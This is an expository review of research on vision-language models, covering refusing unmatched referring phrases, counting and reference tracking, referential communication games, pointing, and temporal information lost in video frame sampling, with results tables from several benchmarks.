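In all these items, the object is in the picture, so a model that always draws a box is never penalised for doing so and may be right by luck. In ordinary use, the cup a user asks about may be gone, or the user may have misremembered its colour, and the model should say so. Drawing a box around another cup would resemble a mirage, except that here the model has a picture, and it contradicts the phrase.

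Two datasets include such cases. gRefCOCO has phrases that match several objects or none. FineCops-Ref starts with a phrase that fits the picture and changes either one slightly, such as by replacing "in front of" with "behind". Some changes reorder or swap words, much as in Winoground. These altered examples are close to the minimal pairs that a grounding test needs, because a model has to detect one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate description.

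Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, measured how often models correctly refuse to draw a box.

| Model | FineCops-Ref | gRefCOCO (validation set) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.6% | 65.7% |

The newer generation is far better, but the largest model refuses less reliably than one with 4 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't solve this problem.

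RefBench-PRO suggests that the newer models' refusals are fragile. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected only 15.8% of its phrases with no match, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 23.6%. When Gao, Li and colleagues replaced the request for a box with a yes-or-no question about whether the object was there, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose to 64.2%. A request to locate something implies that it exists, which may also be why scores rose when Miah and colleagues asked models to classify a picture before answering. But the five models that answered the yes-or-no question scored between 47% and 64%, where guessing would earn 50%, so a better prompt doesn't make them reliable at telling whether an object is there.

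### Teaching models to refuse

Yang and colleagues trace the failure to training. Standard examples always contain the described object, so a random box is occasionally right but "none" never is. The obvious remedy is to add examples where "none" is correct. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on 2,000 items from FineCops-Ref, half of them with no match.

| Training | Object present: located | Object absent: refused | Overall |
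|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Imitating the correct answers | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% |

Plain imitation almost eliminated the false boxes, but it also made the model refuse most of the time when the object was there. "None" is a short, fixed answer, while a box requires four accurate numbers, so the model learned the easier answer first. Its refusals also didn't generalise to gRefCOCO, whose phrases come from a different source. There, the same model refused in only 12.8% of the cases where it should have. It had probably learned to recognise something about FineCops-Ref's altered items, which would be the kind of shortcut that FineCops-Ref was designed to exclude.

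In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to the same item, here eight, and training makes the answers that earn more than the group's average more likely. If the model never answers "none", training stalls on items with no match, because all eight answers are boxes, all earn zero, and no answer beats the average. Yang and colleagues therefore force a refusal into any such group. The refusal earns 1 against an average of 1/8, so training makes refusals more likely.

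Forced refusals could easily produce a model that refuses everything, so two other rules counteract this. When the object exists, a correct box scores 1, a wrong box 0 and a refusal −1, so even a wrong box is better than a refusal. Items with no match also count for only half as much in training. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 1 increased correct refusals from 59.5% to 74.5%, but reduced correct boxes from 69.0% to 60.9%.

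In a second stage, the model also has to explain its refusal, and it gets a higher reward if it mentions both the wrong detail and the right one, as in "the cup is in front of the lamp, not behind it". This added less than 2 points to either kind of accuracy. Human raters gave the explanations 3.7 out of 5 for faithfulness to the picture, against 2.9 for the imitation-trained model's. The reward rule checks only for the expected words, so it doesn't distinguish an explanation that guided the answer from one written to get the reward.

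The improvement carries over to other phrases. On gRefCOCO's validation set, correct refusals rose from 6.4% to 71.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 38.2% to 64.9%. Qwen3-VL-4B, which already refused fairly well, gained 8 points in correct refusals and 3 points in overall accuracy.

Yang and colleagues say that a higher overall score means a strictly better model, but this holds only for a fixed share of phrases with no match, which is a quarter in FineCops-Ref. Based on the percentages in the table, the untrained model would score higher than theirs if fewer than about 7% of phrases had no match, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would score higher than theirs if more than about 40% had none. A robot that searches for misplaced objects will encounter many more absent targets than a program that labels photographs, so the best balance depends on how the model will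 be used.

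## Keeping track of objects across reasoning steps and conversation

Finding "the red cup that isn't chipped" only requires a model to identify one object, but counting requires it to track objects over several steps. To count the triangles in a diagram, a model has to decide whether each shape is a triangle and keep track of which shapes it has already checked. It can recognise every triangle and still give the wrong total because it counted one twice.

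*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 mini counts one ellipse twice. The model's written reasoning refers to shapes by vague locations such as "on the left side". When the researchers print a number above every shape, the model lists the ellipses by number and gets the total right. They call the problem the *reference gap*, a term from an earlier DeepSeek report for when a model's words lose their link to particular objects or places while it reasons.

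### The same scene with and without marks

To measure the gap, the team built ReGap-Bench, which has five tasks with 200 computer-drawn scenes each. Software draws every scene plain and then again with added numbers, light grey shading or faint grid lines. The objects, the question and the correct answer stay the same, so the effect of a mark $c$ is simply the difference in accuracy from the plain version $c_0$:

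$$\Delta(c) = \text{Acc}(c) - \text{Acc}(c_0).$$

The marks come from a 1984 theory by Shimon Ullman, which breaks complex visual perception into simple operations such as marking a visited item or filling in a bounded region. Chen and colleagues expected each mark to help most on tasks that need the matching operation. The table gives the gains for those matched pairs across five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-38B.

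| Task | Mark | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the shapes of one class | Number above each shape | 6.0 to 17.5 |
| Rank clocks by the time they show | Numerals on the dials | 8.5 to 25.0 |
| Rank shapes by size | Shading | 4.0 to 11.0 |
| Rank shapes by size | Grid lines | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Predict the result of three geometric transformations | Grid lines | 2.0 to 5.5 |
| Rank angles by size | Shading inside the angle | Small |

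A gain of 2 points on 200 scenes is a net change of four scenes, so the smallest gains could be luck. The gains from printed numbers are much less likely to be. They also varied with how the models already counted. On plain counting scenes, Gemini numbered the objects itself in 52% of its responses and scanned by rows or columns in another 31.5%. Printed numbers added only 6 points for Gemini. GPT-5.4 mini used either method in 15.5% of its responses and gained about 17 points.

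Not all extra marks helped. On the counting task, numbers raised average accuracy by 11.3 points and shading by 1.7, while grid lines lowered it by 4.1. On the clocks, average accuracy rose from 23.9% with bare dials to 25.3% with two numerals, 31.8% with four and 38.0% with all twelve.

Numbers also help larger models. Chen and colleagues ran six Qwen3-VL models, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the counting task. Larger models generally counted better, but numbers still added between 9.0 and 23.5 points at every size, and the gain did not steadily decline as the models grew.

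An agent can also draw the marks itself. The team gave a GPT-5.5 coding agent written rules for choosing a mark and a script for drawing it, then tested it on 100 questions about street maps. On the 41 questions where it chose numbers as marks, its score rose from 63.7% to 70.1%.

### Is the problem reference or perception?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reference gap is a bottleneck distinct from perception. Their most direct evidence is a check they ran only on Claude. It counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the plain scenes. When shown a single shape cut out of a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to the class in question 95.9% of the time. Yet it counted the shapes in that class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. The researchers infer that most of the miscounts do not come from missing or misreading shapes.

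That inference is weaker than it looks, because small errors add up over a scene. The scenes average 19 shapes. If Claude misjudged each shape 4.1% of the time, independently, it would judge all 19 correctly in only

$$0.959^{19} \approx 45\%$$

of scenes, which is well below its actual score. This estimate is too gloomy, since two errors can cancel and few models would take a circle for a parallelogram. Suppose instead that Claude erred only on shapes of the class it was counting, of which there are 3.2 per scene on average. It would then be right in about $0.959^{3.2} \approx 87\%$ of scenes. Misjudged shapes could therefore explain anything from just under half of the miscounts to all of them.

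The first part of the check is also evidence against lost references as the main cause of Claude's miscounts. Claude could count every shape, which requires the same bookkeeping as counting the triangles, although the arrangement in rows and columns may make the overall total easier. If lost references caused most of the miscounts, numbering the shapes should have recovered most of the missing 28 points, but it recovered 6. The case for a reference gap is stronger for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen, which gained about 17 points each, but the researchers did not run the two checks on them.

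The clock results raise a different difficulty because they don't clearly separate reference from perception. Reading one clock involves no switching between objects, yet numerals on the dial improved it considerably. When Gemini stated a time, it came within five minutes on 58.2% of the bare dials and 82.5% of the numbered ones. Claude's figures were 10.6% and 28.6%. Chen and colleagues count this as reference, because the numerals give the model fixed points for placing the hands. But a mark that makes it easier to see where a hand points also aids perception, and if "reference" covers both, the experiment can't be used to distinguish them. GPT-5.4 mini fits their account better. When it gave a time, it read about 90% of clocks correctly with or without numerals, but it gave no time for 34% of the bare clocks and only 12% of the numbered ones.

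The paired scenes show that marks help and that the kind of mark matters, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from better tracking. One way to find out would be to have a program do the tracking by showing the model each shape in turn, then add up the answers and compare the total with the model's own count.

### Asking before choosing

In conversation, speakers often settle what a phrase refers to over several turns. One person says "the dark basket", the other asks "the round one?", and they carry on once they agree. This process is called communicative grounding, and a test that gives the model a single finished phrase doesn't measure it.

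*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) uses a matching game to study how models keep track of objects in conversation. A director sees 10 or 12 pictures in order. A matcher sees the same pictures shuffled, usually with a few extras, and has to reproduce the director's order. The pictures show dogs, baskets or tangrams, which are abstract figures made from geometric pieces. GPT-5.4 plays the director, using descriptions that people gave in earlier studies, and eight models take turns as the matcher.

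The game has four forms. In the first, the matcher gets a full description of each picture and can't reply. In the second, it can also ask questions. In the third, it starts with one uninformative detail and has to ask for the rest. In the fourth, it gets no description and can only ask questions that the director answers with yes, no or unclear. Guessing would score between 6% and 8%.

| Model | Full description | Full description and questions | One detail and questions | Yes-or-no questions only |
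|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

The first column explains most of the differences between models. A model that can't match a good description to a picture gains little from asking questions. The two best models score no lower when they start from one detail, so they can evidently ask for what is missing. GPT-5.4 mini, which asked the fewest questions, loses almost 11 points.

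Every model does worst in the last form, partly because of the game itself. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so even a perfect questioner needs about four answers to identify one picture among 12 to 18. The director's description also may not mention the feature that the matcher asks about. No people played this form, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

Wang and Rambow compare the models with people who played the ordinary game. When each model's best form was used for each set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.8 points behind the human matchers overall and level with them on one set of baskets, while GPT-5.5 was 25.3 points behind overall. However, the researchers kept only human conversations with high accuracy (at least 80% for one set of baskets and 90% for the tangrams) in which the pair did not get worse over later rounds. The models were therefore compared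 with successful pairs, who had also talked freely.

The matchers could change an earlier choice when later information contradicted it, but they did so in less than 2% of cases. Of the 49 changes, 26 corrected a mistake, 18 replaced one wrong picture with another and five replaced a correct picture with a wrong one. The models were also overconfident, most of all when they had to ask for the missing information.

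### Rounds of the same game

People get better at this game with practice, agreeing on a short name for each object and reusing it. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched the same 12 baskets in four rounds, with the order changed each time. A person or GPT-5.2, a large vision-language model (LVLM) run without its reasoning mode, could play either role. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent".

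Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% in the first round to over 90% in the fourth, while using fewer words. Pairs of models started higher, at 92.2%, but fell to 76.6%. They used about three times as many words as the people in the first round and barely reduced that number in later rounds. Accuracy declined most when the model directed a human matcher, starting at 85% and dropping by about 15 points a round, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. People who had played with a model rated their partner below 3 out of 5 on average for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, while human partners received between 4.25 and 4.88.

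Zeng and colleagues took the results as a sign that the model could not build common ground, the shared understanding that lets people say less. Their set-up offers another explanation. They gave the model the transcript of earlier rounds but not the pictures, reasoning that a human player could no longer see them either. But a person can remember what the "scary rodent" looked like, while the model had no record of which basket those words referred to.

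A follow-up study, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), kept the earlier pictures in the prompt and marked which baskets the matcher had placed correctly. This time, accuracy stayed high over five rounds for pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5. The follow-up also changed how the matcher saw its own progress and gave it a record of its earlier choices, so the pictures may not fully explain the improvement. Still, missing information seems a more likely cause of the decline in the first study than a fixed limit of the model. A few sessions in the first study also support this explanation, since pairs with reasoning switched on finished the fourth round at 92% to 100% accuracy.

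When told to be "concise but informative", GPT-5.2 pairs still used about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710. A second prompt told the director to make descriptions as short as possible and to use one or two words in later rounds, which cut the totals by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5% because some of its short labels no longer singled out one basket.

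Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models can shorten their descriptions when told to but do not infer on their own that a shared history allows it. The two prompts differ in format and in how they tell the players to interact, so the instruction to be brief may not be the only cause of the difference. Pairing two copies of one model is also an easy test of shared labels, since both are likely to interpret a basket in the same way. Mixed pairs of a human and a model matter more in practice, but the follow-up did not include any. In a similar study with tangrams by Cameron Jones and colleagues, human pairs and model pairs both improved, but mixed pairs did poorly even when a prompt told the model to write like a person.

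### Pronouns and half-finished phrases

Players in these games describe objects at length, whereas people in ordinary conversation often just say "it". In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) recorded 6.7 hours of conversation in which one person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, showed another around a simulated flat. Of the main speaker's 4,211 references to objects, 49% were pronouns.

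The researchers then gave models the speaker's view at the moment of each reference, either with the current utterance alone or with some of the preceding conversation. A model had to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. People recruited online saw the same views and clicked on the object. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL, which did best of the five models, all now old, when the conversation was supplied.

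| Reference | People: utterance only | People: with conversation | Qwen2.5-VL: utterance only | Qwen2.5-VL: with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("the black sofa in the corner") | 73% | 62% | 52% | 53% |
| Partial ("the yellowish one", "there") | 48% | 61% | 23% | 30% |
| Pronoun ("it", "that") | 37% | 55% | 6% | 30% |

People only had to click inside the right box, which is easier than drawing it as the model did, so the gap between people and the model is smaller than it appears. The partial category also combines phrases that omit the noun with words for places and parts of objects, so omitted nouns have no separate score.

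Splitting the task into two steps raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on pronouns from 30% to 50%. The model first read the conversation without the picture and rewrote the reference as a full phrase, such as "the wall painting" for "it". Then it looked for that phrase in the picture. The same model did both steps, so it already had both abilities but had failed to combine them in one pass. The score reached 57% when GroundingDINO, a detector that can't follow a conversation, did the second step. A newer model that reasons before it answers might do the rewriting unprompted, but Deichler and colleagues did not test one.

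Rewriting the utterance from text alone can't help when the speaker says "that" and points. People still identified what 37% of the pronouns referred to from a single utterance and picture. Deichler and colleagues think seeing the speaker's hand helped them. The models often drew their box around the hand itself.

### Following a pointing finger

In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) test how models interpret pointing gestures in still pictures from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses. A hand points at something, and the model is asked a question such as "How do I use this?" Most of the 11,729 questions use simulated rooms, where software can check that a straight line from the fingertip reaches the target. The rest use frames that eight volunteers recorded in shops, streets and homes.

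People answered 95.9% correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best commercial model tested, answered 62.7% correctly. Random guessing would score 30.2%, which puts Gemini about halfway between guessing and human performance. Li and colleagues report that models tend to choose an object that is close to the hand or stands out, instead of following the line of the finger. They call this referential hallucination. It works as a shortcut because people often point at nearby, conspicuous things.

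The overall score can change because some of the questions also test other skills, such as reading a label or rejecting a false assumption. After extra training on the simulated pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved by 7 points on the real ones. Its score on trick questions rose from 69% to 95%, but its score on questions that only ask what the object is or looks like rose from 36.5% to just 37.5%, so it had apparently learned little about where fingers point in real scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same training, gained over 12 points on these basic questions. A simulator could provide a stricter test with pairs of pictures that show the same room with only the finger moved.

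*Beyond Language* (2026) has over 15,000 more examples of pointing but also uses still pictures. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 short video clips from smart glasses. In one example, the wearer points at two black pots, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B both say that the pots have different colours.

Choi and colleagues address this by giving the model the hand's position explicitly. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame, and a small network turns them into one extra token, which is placed beside that frame's visual tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model with these tokens averaged 68.1% over six kinds of question, 5.4% above InternVL3-14B. One kind can't be answered from any single frame, because the wearer points at several objects in turn and asks about "the second object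 I pointed at", so the model has to use the order of the gestures.

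## How timing is lost when a video becomes a set of frames

To answer a question about the second object someone pointed at, a model needs a frame of each gesture and a record of which came first. Timing can be lost at any of the steps that prepare the video for the language model. Software first picks a limited number of frames, and an encoder turns each one into vectors. A merging step then reduces the number of vectors, and position codes or written labels mark the time.

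### Choosing the frames

An ordinary video has about 30 frames per second (FPS), but models receive far fewer. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, ran Qwen3-VL at 2 FPS with at most 2,048 frames, GPT-5 at 1 FPS, and InternVL3.5 with 32 evenly spaced frames per video, whatever the length. Qwen3-VL therefore gets the full 2 FPS only for videos up to about 17 minutes long. In a one-hour video, its frames are 1.8 seconds apart and InternVL3.5's are almost two minutes apart.

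Suppose an event lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random moment, while the software takes $r$ frames per second. The chance that at least one frame falls within the event is

$$P = \min(1, d \times r).$$

If a hand taps a cup for 0.3 seconds, sampling at 1 FPS catches the tap with probability 0.3. Counting three such taps at unrelated moments requires catching all three, which has probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. A rate of about 3.3 FPS guarantees at least one frame of each tap. Seeing which way the hand moved takes at least two frames, and guaranteeing them requires about 7 FPS.

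Regular movement can fool the sampling in another way. If someone shakes a cup exactly twice a second, its position is

$$x(t) = A \sin(2\pi \times 2t + \varphi),$$

where $A$ is the size of the swing and $\varphi$ its starting point. At 1 FPS, exactly two full swings pass between frames, so $x$ is the same in every frame and the cup looks still. Sampling at 2 FPS has the same problem, because one full swing passes between frames. If the cup moves at 2.1 swings a second, frames taken at 1 FPS show a slow drift that takes ten seconds to complete one swing. Engineers call this aliasing, and avoiding it takes more than two frames per swing, here more than 4 FPS. Nobody shakes a cup that regularly, so a real one would seem to jump between positions, but the frames still wouldn't reveal how fast it was moving. Accurate timestamps wouldn't help, because the movement between frames is missing.

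### Merging and dropping tokens

Even the chosen frames produce more vectors than the language model can easily handle. Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A picture of 256 by 256 pixels therefore takes 64 tokens instead of 256. In a video, two consecutive frames share one set of tokens. The last stage of the model's pre-training used sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, enough for at most 4,096 pairs of frames that size, or about 68 minutes at 2 FPS. Sharper frames use more tokens, so fitting in a longer video means sampling fewer frames per second, lowering their resolution or both.

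Other designs drop tokens altogether. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) keeps the patches that contain motion, a rule borrowed from video compression, which stores an occasional complete frame and mostly just the changes in between. Replacing these patches with ones without motion lowered scores on detailed tests of timing, and replacing them with moving patches from unrelated videos lowered scores even further. The model was therefore using what moved in the scene, so a rule that dropped those patches to save space would have removed information it relied on.

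### Position codes and written times

The language model also needs the order of the frames, which position codes supply by altering each token's vector according to its place in the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL tied these codes to the actual time in seconds. The Qwen team gave that up because the codes became very large and widely spaced in long videos, and because learning them took training clips at many frame rates. Qwen3-VL keeps position codes for order but adds the time, such as "3.0 seconds", as ordinary text before each group of frames.

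*TimeLens* (2025) compared ways of marking time for models that predict when an event starts and ends in a video. On videos of household activities, the predicted interval's overlap with the correct one averaged 48.3% with times written between the frames and 46.3% with times painted onto the frames. Writing frame numbers in place of seconds gave 45.6%, and position codes alone gave 36.6%. Some of the gap for position codes may come from training, because all 12 of their scores are identical to those of Time-R1-7B, a separately trained model.

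A model that receives both frames and position codes may rely on only one of them for order. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, reversed the frames of a clip but kept each frame's original position code. If the background originally changed from pink to blue, the frames now ran from blue to pink, but the codes still put pink first. Qwen3-VL answered "blue to pink", following the frames, and Molmo2 answered "pink to blue", following the codes. Molmo2 described the reversed clip correctly when the codes matched the new frame order, so changing the codes alone flipped its answer.

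Rahman scored each answer against both the forward and the reversed event, because a fall in accuracy alone wouldn't have shown whether a model had followed the reversed frames or been confused by the conflict. Qwen3-VL gave the reversed answer 2.4 times as often as chance. The two models look alike on the ordinary test, where each scores about 20 points higher with the full video than with a single frame.

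Their designs suggest a reason. In Qwen3-VL, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which already gives the sequence a direction. Molmo2's visual tokens can draw on both earlier and later ones, so it depends on the codes to tell them apart. This may not be the whole explanation, since PerceptionLM also restricts tokens to earlier ones, but its result fell between those of the other two.

### Three errors with the same output

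Suppose a woman taps a cup and then lifts it, but a model's output puts the lift first. This error could have three causes, each requiring a different check.

| What went wrong | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| No frame shows the tap | Inspect the frames the model received, then add frames from the tap | The added frames correct the answer |
| The frames show both actions, but the model's internal state doesn't represent their order | Train a probe to predict the order from the internal state | The probe does no better than chance at any layer |
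| The internal state represents the order, but the answer doesn't depend on it | Reverse the frames and their codes together, and run the probe again | The probe's prediction reverses and the answer stays the same |

A probe's result depends on which layers it covers. Rahman found that a linear probe could barely predict frame order from the vectors entering the language model, but that the order became readable across the middle layers. Someone who probed only the input would wrongly conclude that the order was lost. Even when a probe succeeds, the classifier may be extracting information that the model itself can't use. A stronger test is to copy internal states from a run with ordered frames into a run with shuffled ones. If this restores the correct answer, the later layers can use the order once they have it.

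Shuffling the frames and checking whether the answer changes requires no access to the model's internals, but it can't distinguish between the last two errors. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that shuffling hardly changed emotion scores and took this as definitive evidence that models treat a video as an unordered "bag of frames". However, the scores would also have stayed the same if the models had represented the order but not needed it to recognise an emotion.

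An outsider can test a closed model by writing out the video's events with their times and asking the same question about the text. If the model answers correctly, it can reason about order, and the problem lies in getting the order from the video. The test doesn't show whether the model's internal state lacked the order or the model failed to use it.

### Moment-Video: events of half a second

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about brief events, each with its own video. The questions ask whether something happened, how many times, how it happened, or what state it left behind. The researchers timed every event needed to answer 300 of the questions, and the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. At 1 FPS, the formula gives an event of that length a 54% chance of appearing in at least one frame.

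The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, while people scored 84% on a sample of 200 questions. At 1 FPS, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The ranking depends on the input. Seed-2.0-Pro got its top score using its provider's own video processing, whose frame rate the researchers couldn't see. With 1 FPS and at most 64 frames, it scored 24.0%, below the 33.1% of the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite.

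More frames helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 38.3% at 5 FPS but fell to 36.3% at 8 FPS. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose only from 24.1% at 1 FPS to 25.3% at 8 FPS.

To find out how many errors came from missing frames, two people judged whether the frames each model received for the 300 timed questions contained enough evidence to answer them.

| Model | Enough evidence at 1 FPS | Accuracy on those | Enough evidence at 8 FPS | Accuracy on those |
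|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 questions | 38.5% | 253 questions | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 | 31.9% | 291 | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69 | 29.0% | 278 | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 | 30.4% | 278 | 21.2% |

At 1 FPS, Qwen3.6-27B made 226 errors, 179 of them on questions whose frames lacked some of the evidence. At 8 FPS, 9 errors were of that kind, but the total fell only to 208. Missing evidence therefore doesn't explain most of the errors at 8 FPS. The audit may somewhat overstate how many errors need another explanation, because the inspectors knew the correct answers and so knew what to look for. The human score of 84% doesn't show whether people could answer from the frames alone, since those people watched the video.

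Using AKS, a method that favours frames that seem relevant to the question, didn't help here either. Liu and colleagues gave models 64 frames per video, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 21.2% with an adapted version of AKS, against 21.4% with evenly spaced frames. The evenly spaced frames already included 582 of the 609 timed events, while the adapted AKS selection included 567. AKS did help in *LDDR* (2026), where it raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 28.1% to 40.2% on LVBench, a test with much longer videos, when the model could receive only eight frames. Selection is most useful when the frame limit is so low that the model must miss most of the video.

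The researchers also shuffled the frames for all 1,000 questions. In a separate test on the 300 timed questions, they removed the frames that showed the decisive events. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Shuffled: Qwen3.6 | Shuffled: InternVL3.5 | Shuffled: Gemma 4 | Removed: Qwen3.6 | Removed: InternVL3.5 | Removed: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.5 | −12.5 | −10.0 | −15.0 |
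| How many times? | −10.4 | −3.4 | −9.1 | −15.5 | −6.3 | −7.0 |
| How did it happen? | −8.4 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −14.1 | −7.6 | −14.1 |
| What resulted? | −5.9 | −4.7 | −3.5 | −19.2 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| All questions | −7.9 | −2.4 | −5.2 | −15.0 | −7.7 | −10.7 |

Shuffling the frames didn't hurt performance on questions about whether something happened, which a single well-timed frame can often answer. It hurt Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 most on counting, probably because scattering the frames of one action makes it look like several. These models therefore use frame order to some extent, and they use the decisive event when the frames show it.

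The removal results are less precise because they come from only 300 questions, of which 26 are about what resulted. Qwen3.6's drop of 19.2 points on those 26 is a net loss of five correct answers. Removing frames also leaves a gap in the video, so a control with the same number of frames removed from elsewhere would help show how much of the drop is due to losing the event itself.

### SpookyBench: content that no single frame contains

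A brief event still looks like something in the frame that catches it. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame is black-and-white noise and a word, object or scene appears only through movement. For words and objects, the software starts with a mask of the shape and two noise patterns, $N_1$ and $N_2$. The pixel at $(x, y)$ at time $t$ is

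$$F_t(x, y) = \begin{cases} N_1(x,\, y + vt) & \text{inside the shape} \\ N_2(x,\, y - vt) & \text{outside it,} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the speed, and the patterns wrap around at the edges. The noise inside the shape slides one way and the noise outside slides the other. People group the specks that move together and see the shape, which disappears when they pause the video.

Six people identified about 98% of the videos, while every model scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sampling could explain part of this gap, because people also scored 0% when the researchers showed them the videos at 1 FPS. They reached 59% at 10 FPS and 95% at 20 FPS. GPT-4o and three Qwen models still scored 0% at every rate up to 30 FPS, so low frame rates can't be the whole explanation for their scores. That test didn't include any Gemini models. If Gemini received 1 FPS, its score is weak evidence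 of what it could do with more frames.

Upadhyay and colleagues ran two experiments to answer the objection that models have had no reason to learn this skill because no ordinary video looks like this. They first trained two open models on 400 of these videos, and both still scored 0% on the test. They then used a standard program to compute where the direction of movement changes and drew those boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 51.5%, although both stayed below 4% on moving scenes.

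The second experiment shows that the information is in the videos and that the models can often recognise the shapes once someone draws them. It doesn't show that the architecture makes the task impossible. Four hundred videos may be too few to teach a model to compare tiny specks across frames, especially if its encoder has already discarded their exact positions. In that case, the language model wouldn't receive the changes between frames in usable form, even though the full model had received the frames.

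The *Time Blindness* (2026) project page, updated for the paper's conference presentation in June 2026, still lists 0% for every model. The newest models listed are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the result provides no direct evidence about later models.

A test without noise gives some support to the broader concern. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified which of six ways a camera was moving 98% of the time, while eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was again from 2025. Camera movement is common in real video, so unfamiliar images are a less likely explanation for the low scores here.

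### Saying when an event happens

In some tests, the model must give the start and end times of an event. The score is intersection over union, as for boxes, but computed on time instead of area. If the event runs from 10 to 20 seconds and the model answers 14 to 24, the two intervals share 6 seconds and together cover 14, so the score is 6/14, or about 0.43.

Older tests of this kind have many faulty labels. *TimeLens* manually checked three popular tests and found inaccurate times for 34.9% of the items in Charades-STA, the set of household videos. Some open models had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original labels but fell well behind it on the corrected ones. The table gives average overlap with the corrected labels.

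| Model | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 58.1% | 70.4% |
| TimeLens-8B | 55.2% | 53.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.8% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.3% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

TimeLens-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training on this task, which evidently makes up for a good deal of size.

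These percentages need a baseline, because a system can achieve some overlap without using the video. *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020) built one baseline that draws intervals from the times common in the training data, and another that also uses the first verb of the query. The verb can help predict when an event occurs. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) shows that in one version of the household dataset, events described with "play" mostly fall in the first half of the video. *A Survey on Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) reports that guessing from such statistics beat some trained models. Newer tests are designed to prevent this. *RVG-Bench* (2026), for instance, reports a check that its events are spread widely over the length of the videos.

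Always guessing the same part of the video still scores above zero when events are spread out. If every event fills 20% of its video and is equally likely to fall anywhere, guessing the middle 20% gives an average overlap of about 0.19. If events and guesses both fill 10%, the average is about 0.09. *Investigating Query-Insensitive Behavior in Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2026) tried these guesses on real datasets and got 0.248 on HCSTVG-v2 with the middle 20% and 0.089 on VidSTG with the middle 10%.

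The same study gave a trained model the VidSTG videos with an empty query, and the model scored 0.399. It must have used the video, since the fixed guess did so much worse, but without a description of the event it presumably picked out whatever was most noticeable. A test can detect a model that ignores the query by asking about several events in the same video, because the model will give the same interval each time.

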